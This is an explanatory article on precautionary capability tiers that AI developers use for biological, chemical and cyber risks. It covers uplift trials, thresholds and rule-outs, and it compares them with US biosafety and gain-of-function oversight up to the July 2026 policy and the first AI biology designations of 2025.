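# Precautionary capability tiers for dual-use AI models

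## What a capability tier is and how a model is placed in one

A capability tier is a set of safeguards that an AI developer applies to every model whose abilities reach a stated level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers have published tier schemes since 2023. The schemes cover a short list of severe dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Each company commits to protecting a model more strongly once the model could help someone cause such a disaster. The decision to place a model in a tier is called a designation.

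Dual-use models are useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. A model that can help a vaccine researcher find out why a culture will not grow can give the same help to someone growing the organism for an attack. Developers therefore tend to leave the ability in the model and put conditions on its use.

People argue about the timing of these precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety practice in aviation and nuclear power developed through learning from accidents. AI developers act before there is demonstrated harm, meaning damage, or a serious attempt at it, that has occurred and can be traced to use of a model. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its safeguards may have to address "harms that have never been realized". The usual defence of acting this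 early is that an engineered epidemic offers no second chance to learn. A sceptic can answer that nobody has measured a harm that nobody has seen. Much of what follows describes how developers try to measure such harms anyway.

### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Their main measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline of other tools. In an invented example, 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model. The uplift is five percentage points, but it can also be reported as a 50% relative increase, which sounds much more alarming.

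Novice uplift is the help a model gives to people with basic technical training, and expert uplift is the help it gives to trained specialists. Novice uplift could increase the number of people able to make a known weapon, while expert uplift could lead to a weapon worse than any now known. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the forum's members and the biosafety specialists it consulted fully agree only on the importance of measuring the help that low-skilled people get. Several companies also have thresholds for expert uplift.

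Developers also differ in the baseline they compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time of the comparison. With a moving baseline like Amazon's, a long series of models can add up to a large change even if each is only slightly better than the tools around it and none registers as significant. A fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison then counts help that people can now get elsewhere. It therefore becomes a worse measure each year of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

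Developers have also disagreed about whether a rival's model belongs in the baseline. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, excluded other companies' language models, arguing that a competitor's dangerous product does not make one's own acceptable. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change, the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

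### Four ways of drawing the line

A developer can draw the line between tiers in terms of risk, compute, outcomes or capabilities.

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm that the developer or a regulator will not accept. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) gives the example of a scheme that tolerates a 1% chance of serious harm and rejects a 5% chance. The paper describes estimating probability and severity as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation, and recommends that AI developers do it where they can. Estimating the risk of bioterrorism would require knowing how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them would turn to a model, and how often they would succeed, and most of this information is missing.

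Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The developer knows this amount before running any tests, but it is only loosely related to what the model can do in biology. Outcome thresholds start from a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and the developer assesses how much a model would contribute to it. This focuses the assessment on the eventual harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and harder to test.

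A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which stricter safeguards are due. Most developers use capability thresholds for biology, and the Frontier Model Forum's reason is that ability is easier to measure than risk and is a better guide to risk than compute. The wording often combines capability and outcome. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold in May 2025 was the ability to assist a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

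A developer can establish that a model has crossed a capability threshold without knowing how likely anyone is to be hurt. The thresholds are also open to interpretation because they use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which the Frontier Model Forum concedes leave developers to use their own judgement. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, every company got less than 25% of the available marks for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

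### From a feared outcome to a set of safeguards

OpenAI's treatment of biology shows the whole sequence, starting with the outcome the company wants to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a danger closely only if AI could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, the relevant ability can be measured, existing tools don't already let people do the same thing, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

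A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can fully produce a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

Testing begins with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. More expensive work can follow, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single evaluation can settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and recommends judging by the accumulated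 evidence.

Placing a model in a tier takes judgment as well as a test score. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the results, considers how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

If a model reaches a given level, the safeguards for that level must be in place. Four kinds of safeguard are common across the industry.

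- **Refusals.** The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and often adds classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers as they pass.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems and human reviewers look through use of the model for signs of misuse, and the developer can cut off an account.
- **Vetted users.** Under managed access, the developer gives a capability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. A vaccine laboratory might get answers that the general public does not.
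- **Protection of the weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, so companies restrict which employees can reach them and may require several people to approve access.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has given up the last of these and can no longer rely on the other three.

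The level also determines when safeguards are due. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. The biology entry in its 2025 framework adds that, at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A designation can go out of date when people find new ways to get more out of an old model, or a new jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals). Caputo and colleagues want developers to reassess released models when this happens. Anthropic also allowed in 2023 for moving a model down a level if defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available by other routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews before release as well. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before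 it goes to outside customers.

### What lies between a plan and an attack

OpenAI's biological evaluations follow five stages of an attack: forming a plan (ideation), obtaining materials and equipment (acquisition), producing the agent in quantity in a laboratory (magnification), turning it into a usable form (formulation), and release. Written questions can test whether a model has knowledge relevant to each stage, for example by asking it to find the mistake in a description of an experiment. They cannot show whether the person reading the answer has the manual skill and laboratory to use it, or the luck to go unnoticed for months.

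Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI puts most of the difficulty there. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she argues that language models help with research and planning, but most of the remaining steps are physical and depend on experience that nobody has fully written down. She calculates that if an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is about 0.8%.

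If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success, a model that made one step certain would double the overall chance, but it would still be under 2%. A model that raised every step to 80% would bring the overall chance to about 21%. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps at one stage or a little at all of them, and a test of planning alone cannot distinguish these cases. The calculation is only a rough one, because real attackers can repeat a failed step, and someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next.

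The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not get anyone past the practical obstacles, so it treats its novice threshold mainly as a signal for further assessment or safeguards. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work are more realistic than a written test, though they also stop well short of an attack. The written test is most useful when a model fails it, because a model that could not answer the questions after a serious attempt to get answers out of it is unlikely to be much of a tutor. A perfect score does not establish whether a model would be a dangerous tutor.

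### Showing and ruling out

That asymmetry matters because developers increasingly ask whether they can rule a capability out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, though it had not yet found that Astra had them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the assessment as preliminary but had already paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

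A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold. As a simplification, suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, where T is the threshold, c is the developer's best estimate of the model's ability, and m is the margin of error. A developer who requires evidence that the model has reached the threshold moves it up a tier only if c − m is at least T. A developer who requires a rule-out leaves the model where it is only if c + m is below T. For every model in between, the two developers reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. The second developer moves such a model up as a precautionary designation, which means that the threshold could not be ruled out but nobody has shown that the model crossed it.

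The size of the disputed zone depends on m, so poor tests produce more precautionary designations. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement of a designation alone whether the model is unusually capable or the tests are unusually imprecise. Caputo and colleagues would deliberately build in the margin as a safety buffer that grows with measurement error and the severity of the tier. They also note that safeguards are often costly and limit what people can do with a model.

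As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have reached a threshold. Once a model scores near the top of a test, that test no longer gives any reason to place it below the threshold. OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways of drawing it out. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

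### The names of the levels

| Developer | Name | What it refers to | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level (ASL-1, ASL-2, ASL-3 and up) | A set of safeguards | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Levels of model capability | December 2023 as levels of risk; April 2025 in the present sense |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | A capability threshold, with an alert threshold below it | May 2024 |

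Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to OpenAI's High, because ASL-3 is a set of protections and High describes what a model can do. Anthropic names its capability thresholds separately. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to make novel ones. OpenAI's definitions may change, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

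Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that work with infectious agents. It acknowledged that the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built, while the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that already exist, and it compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic has since stopped listing the controls for future levels in advance because it found such lists too rigid, and it now uses the ASL names only for protections on models it already has.

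## How life-science research is tiered, from biosafety levels to the US policy of July 2026

The biosafety levels on which Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels are only one part of US oversight of life-science research. They grade laboratories, and a companion scale of risk groups grades organisms. The Federal Select Agent Program licenses people to hold the pathogens and toxins on a government list. Dual-use review grades experiments by the damage that could result if they succeeded. One project can be subject to all of these rules.

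| System | What it classifies | What it mainly guards against | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk groups and biosafety levels | Organisms and laboratories | Accidental infection and escape | Guidance, partly a condition of funding |
| Select Agent Program | Possession, use and transfer of listed agents | Theft and misuse | Federal law |
| Dual-use review | Experiments | Misuse of results, and accidents with organisms made more dangerous | Condition of federal funding |

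### Organisms and laboratories

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease, though they had no example of harm. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how the experiments could resume. They recommended matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and not doing a few of the most dangerous ones.

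The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as laboratories gained experience with the technique. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had separately ranked known pathogens by hazard, and the modern scales draw on both efforts.

Organisms in risk group 1 do not make healthy adults ill. Those in group 2 can cause disease, but it is rarely serious and doctors can often prevent or treat it. Group 3 organisms cause serious or fatal disease that may be treatable. There is usually no treatment or vaccine for group 4 organisms.

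A laboratory at biosafety level 1 can be an ordinary room with benches and a sink. At level 2, staff have training in handling pathogens, limit who comes in, and use a ventilated cabinet for work that might release droplets into the air. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows inward through the rooms, and staff open cultures only inside cabinets. At level 4, people working with viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into airtight cabinets through built-in gloves.

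A laboratory's biosafety level is chosen through a risk assessment that considers both the organism and what people plan to do with it, so the level can differ from the organism's risk group. HIV is in risk group 3, for example, but hospitals test blood that may contain it at biosafety level 2, because routine testing does not involve growing large amounts of the virus.

For a natural pathogen, much of the evidence in that assessment comes from past cases of illness in patients and laboratory workers. A newly modified organism has no such record, so the assessors must infer its risks from related organisms.

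The federal manual that sets out the levels is advisory, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But the NIH guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money and work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and each institution must have a biosafety committee. Under the rules in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a level 2 laboratory must tell NIH immediately if an accident clearly exposes someone, while a level 3 or 4 laboratory must do so even if exposure is only possible.

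In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with broader ones that would cover all biohazards, while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk research. The new guidelines would include unmodified human pathogens, which the current ones leave out. Institutions would also have to report every incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). The comment period ran until 19 October 2026.

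### Listed pathogens

Congress created the select-agent rules in response to actual events, whereas Asilomar dealt with a danger that nobody had yet seen. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous agents. It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

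The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register, accept inspections and put its staff through an FBI security check. Extra security requirements apply to Tier 1, the subset of agents that would do the most damage if misused.

The law requires officials to review the list at least every two years, and they can add or remove agents. In 2012 they removed the fungi that cause valley fever. They can also exempt weakened strains that no longer pose a severe threat. In November 2021, according to GAO, HHS added laboratory-made hybrids in which SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, carries genes that help the original SARS virus cause disease.

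A list is easy to apply, since a laboratory either has a listed agent or doesn't, but it doesn't cover an unlisted organism that somebody has made more dangerous. The 2021 entry partly addresses this by naming a kind of modification, though it covers only the kind that officials thought of.

### Experiments of concern

The idea of grading experiments took hold after Australian researchers, who were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice, reported in 2001 that they had made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated animals. GAO cites the worry that terrorists might use the same technique on smallpox.

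In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed that experts review seven kinds of experiment before the work began. The Fink Report listed experiments that would defeat a vaccine, create resistance to useful drugs, make an organism more virulent, make it more transmissible, change the hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing through their existing biosafety committees. It also recommended a national advisory board, which the government set up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

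That arrangement faced its first major test in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. H5N1 can kill people but does not spread easily between them. Both teams worked in high-containment laboratories, and highly pathogenic bird flu was already a select agent, but that left open whether anyone should do the experiments or publish the methods.

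The advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both studies appeared that year. Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped such experiments voluntarily. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until January 2013.

Defenders of the work argued that it identified mutations that public health officials should watch for. Anthony Fauci, who then led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that the benefits outweighed the risks. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the experiments, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus. His first objection is stronger, because a coronavirus pandemic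 does not make H5N1 harmless. GAO counts 41 confirmed human cases linked to US dairy herds since 2024, and researchers are still looking for mutations that might help the virus spread.

### The policies of 2012 to 2025

On 29 March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, the US government issued a review policy for federal agencies. A project came under review only if it combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed experimental effects. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the review could lead to a plan to reduce the risk. If milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

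More rules followed in February 2013. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, called them a direct response to the bird flu controversy and noted that some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy. Universities then took on more of the oversight. A September 2014 policy required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions when work on one of the 15 agents raised dual-use concerns (*Dangerous Research Regs Released*, The Scientist).

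A month later the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1 that summer, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. These incidents weakened confidence that good laboratories would avoid mistakes, though none of them came from the kind of experiment the government paused.

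The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a new procedure for deciding whether to fund such work. White House guidance from earlier that year required departments to review a project before funding it if researchers expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered the principles of the HHS procedure reasonable but thought its review process could be stronger. In 2023 GAO told HHS to develop standard terms so that staff would consistently identify projects that needed review. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

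In May 2024 the White House combined the two lines of policy. Category 1 covered dual-use research with many more agents than the original 15, supervised by institutions and funding agencies. Category 2 covered research that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and required a further review at department level. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would bring more studies under special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's approach, gave the rules an A minus. He found the text clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

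President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but it came more than ten months late. Until the replacement came, the order called for a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order's wording was so broad that it could stop useful studies of modest risk.

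### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but leaves the Select Agent Program in place.

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

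1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of disseminating it;
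5. altering its host range or the tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Most of these outcomes go back to the Fink Report, and their wording stays very close to the 2012 policy. But the government has dropped the list of agents, so the outcomes now apply to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing, and to agents that spoil food, water or materials. It has also replaced review with a ban on federal funding for research that meets the definition.

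Some of the outcomes can result from ordinary laboratory work. Virologists alter the host range of human viruses when they adapt them to mice to test vaccines. Drug developers grow viruses with a new antiviral to find out how resistance arises. Whether the ban applies to such work depends on the second condition. The U.S. government's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. A footnote adds that officials should weigh these harms against the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but does not explain how large the benefits would have to be.

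The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern, whatever the experiment. Other foreign research that could pose a threat needs a risk assessment and adequate local oversight.

### A test of what experts expect

Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is the category below the prohibited one. It "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may fund a project in this category if an independent body reviews it and recommends it as falling outside the prohibited category.

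The key term is "has the potential". An experiment has the potential for an outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect the outcome to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be highly confident that it will occur, but an outcome they consider technically possible yet highly unlikely does not count.

Officials can therefore restrict an experiment without evidence that it, or one like it, has ever hurt anybody. They have to judge what the experiment would produce and how bad the result could be. AI developers also set capability thresholds in anticipation of harm, but they can test the finished model, while officials have to assess a virus that nobody has made yet.

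The definition leaves two thresholds to settle for projects whose consequences could be severe. Such a project needs no special review if experts put the chance of a listed outcome below the first threshold, needs review if they put it between the two, and is ineligible for funding if they put it above the second. The policy describes the first threshold as "non-trivial likelihood" and the second as "substantial risk", but gives a number for neither.

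Two reviewers who agree about the biology could still classify a project with a 10% chance of a listed outcome differently. A reviewer who put the boundaries at 1% and 20% would send it to the review body, while one who put the upper boundary at 5% would consider it prohibited. The calculation does not apply to a project that deliberately seeks a listed outcome, because seeking the outcome satisfies the first condition even if success is unlikely.

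The law firm Butler Snow warns in an analysis on Mondaq that universities will need defensible procedures for telling the two categories apart. The policy's text makes this harder because it allows potential research after review but defines the compulsory risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow" either kind of research. The plan may include changes to the experiment, so the policy most likely means that investigators must redesign a project until it no longer risks a prohibited outcome, though agency guidance will have to confirm this.

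### Attestation, review and penalties

Before applying for federal funds, the scientist who leads a project, called the principal investigator, must determine whether the proposal meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. These duties apply to every life-science proposal, so even a researcher who does not intend to make a pathogen more dangerous must attest to that.

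A project that may qualify goes to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the case. The committee and the investigator prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they add a full assessment and the mitigation plan. Many universities had such committees under the earlier rules. Under UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), the committee's members came from the university's biosafety committee, excluding the community representatives. The new policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local people.

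The agency sends the file to a single, independent, government-wide review body. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and biosafety to law enforcement and ethics. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Reviews can take 30 days or less if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security and the expected benefits exceed the risks. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed.

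The funding agency still makes the final decision. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would give that decision to a Life Sciences Research Security Board instead. GAO describes the board proposed in this bill and a companion House bill as independent, with the power to review and approve funding. According to the July policy's first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation.

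Investigators must keep checking their work after funding begins. If a project may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must also report annually on relevant research funded from other sources. Private companies with no federal funding are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures, and refusing could affect their eligibility for funding later.

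Each year the review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which are investigators' statements that their research is outside the definitions, but the policy sets no minimum. The U.S. government relies heavily on penalties to make up for this limited auditing. Investigators and institutions can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also acknowledge that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which can expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

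The penalties also cover failure to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody anticipated. Cautious investigators therefore have a reason to declare borderline projects or avoid them, since an unnecessary declaration takes time but a missed one could end a laboratory's funding. Many cautious declarations would make it harder for one review body to meet its 90-day target.

### Research on a computer

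The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The exemption explicitly covers software, computational models and their use to design novel biological agents. If a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory, the policy applies as usual.

A team could therefore use federal money to design a virus with a new host range on a computer, but would need to pass review before trying to build it. One practical argument for drawing the line there is that a design cannot infect anyone and many designs will not work. However, the government includes information hazards among the serious consequences it wants to prevent, and a working design is an obvious example, because someone outside the federal funding system could use it to build the virus.

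The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose this over restricting the use of AI in hazardous projects. By November the government had also issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Such rules can catch a dangerous design when someone orders the DNA to build it, while proposed restrictions on the biological data used to develop AI design tools would act earlier.

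### The argument over the policy

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). He argued that the research could significantly endanger American lives and that projects of uncertain risk need independent assessment by a higher authority. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Nextgov, he added that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

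In his article, Bhattacharya also compared the policy to the precautions of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who he said had calculated that the first nuclear chain reaction had zero chance of blowing up Chicago. The comparison makes the policy look better than it is, because experts cannot make that kind of calculation for a modified virus, and the policy does not require them to show that the risk is zero.

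Critics focus on the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the government intended to chill infectious-disease research in general. The text offers little support for her claim about intent, since it protects the development of medical countermeasures. Her prediction of a chill is more plausible, because vague definitions and five-year penalties give researchers good reason to avoid work near the policy's limits.

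The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that closing broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026). The policy lists the kinds of expertise the review body needs but lets the agencies choose its members.

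Wain-Hobson dismisses the society's complaint about broad categories because the categories have been familiar since the Fink Report. He also thinks the first duty should fall on investigators, who know their experiments better than any official does. His answer on the categories misses part of the complaint, because a vague category does much less damage when it leads to a discussion than when it leads to a loss of funding. Fink's committee used the categories to select experiments for review, and the 2012 policy applied similar ones to 15 agents.

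GAO reviewed 18 articles and reports on gain-of-function research of concern and found none that identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic definitively caused by it. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed could not identify one either, though one of the seven considered a laboratory accident possible. The eighth believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because the origin of any pandemic is hard to establish and GAO's sample was small. Seven of the 11 journal articles in the sample were commentaries.

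The benefits are nearly as uncertain. Seven of GAO's experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One supporter said it had helped scientists grow the COVID-19 virus quickly for vaccine testing. An opponent replied that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never arise naturally. The government has therefore imposed a ban to prevent a feared outcome, without a confirmed accident or agreement on what benefits would be lost.

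### What was in place by December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until about 18 October 2026, to establish the review body and 120 days, until about 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. It gave the institutions 180 days, until about 16 January 2027, to set up their review entities, name their responsible officials and start training researchers. One passage also gives departments 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance, so the November deadline is less firm than it looks.

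NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, stated that research already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) told members of a federation of biology societies that the pause began with NIH's instructions of June 2025. In early September, NIH still described the work as paused and had published no implementation guidance.

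The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November, the day the guidance was due, but did not mention any guidance. No agency appears to have publicly announced the review body or the guidance by early December, although one may have acted without attracting attention. Until both exist, potential research has no route back to federal funding, and investigators whose work NIH suspended in 2025 cannot use the review process meant to determine whether they may continue.

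## The first biology designations, 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini

While US agencies were still working on a new policy for risky biology, three AI companies applied their own biological thresholds to new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a High model in July and GPT-5 in August. In November, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level above it. None of the companies claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

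Anthropic published the most detailed evidence, so its decision is the easiest to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testing report released with the models, covers Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The threshold was then called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was a forerunner of CB-1 and also concerned help to people with basic technical training.

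Nearly all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped assess nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

### The plan-writing trial

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric covering the main steps of the process.

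The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divided the two higher scores by the control group's and reported an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. The uplift for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so the model would have made no difference if the trial had counted only plans without them. Deloitte's rubric gives partial credit, so a plan can earn 63% of the marks and still contain a mistake that would stop an attack. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A real attacker would also have more than two days, and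 could go back to the model when a step failed.

Anthropic had set two limits for the trial. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Anthropic considered written plans a much weaker guide to danger than real-world performance, but used similar limits for both as a precaution.

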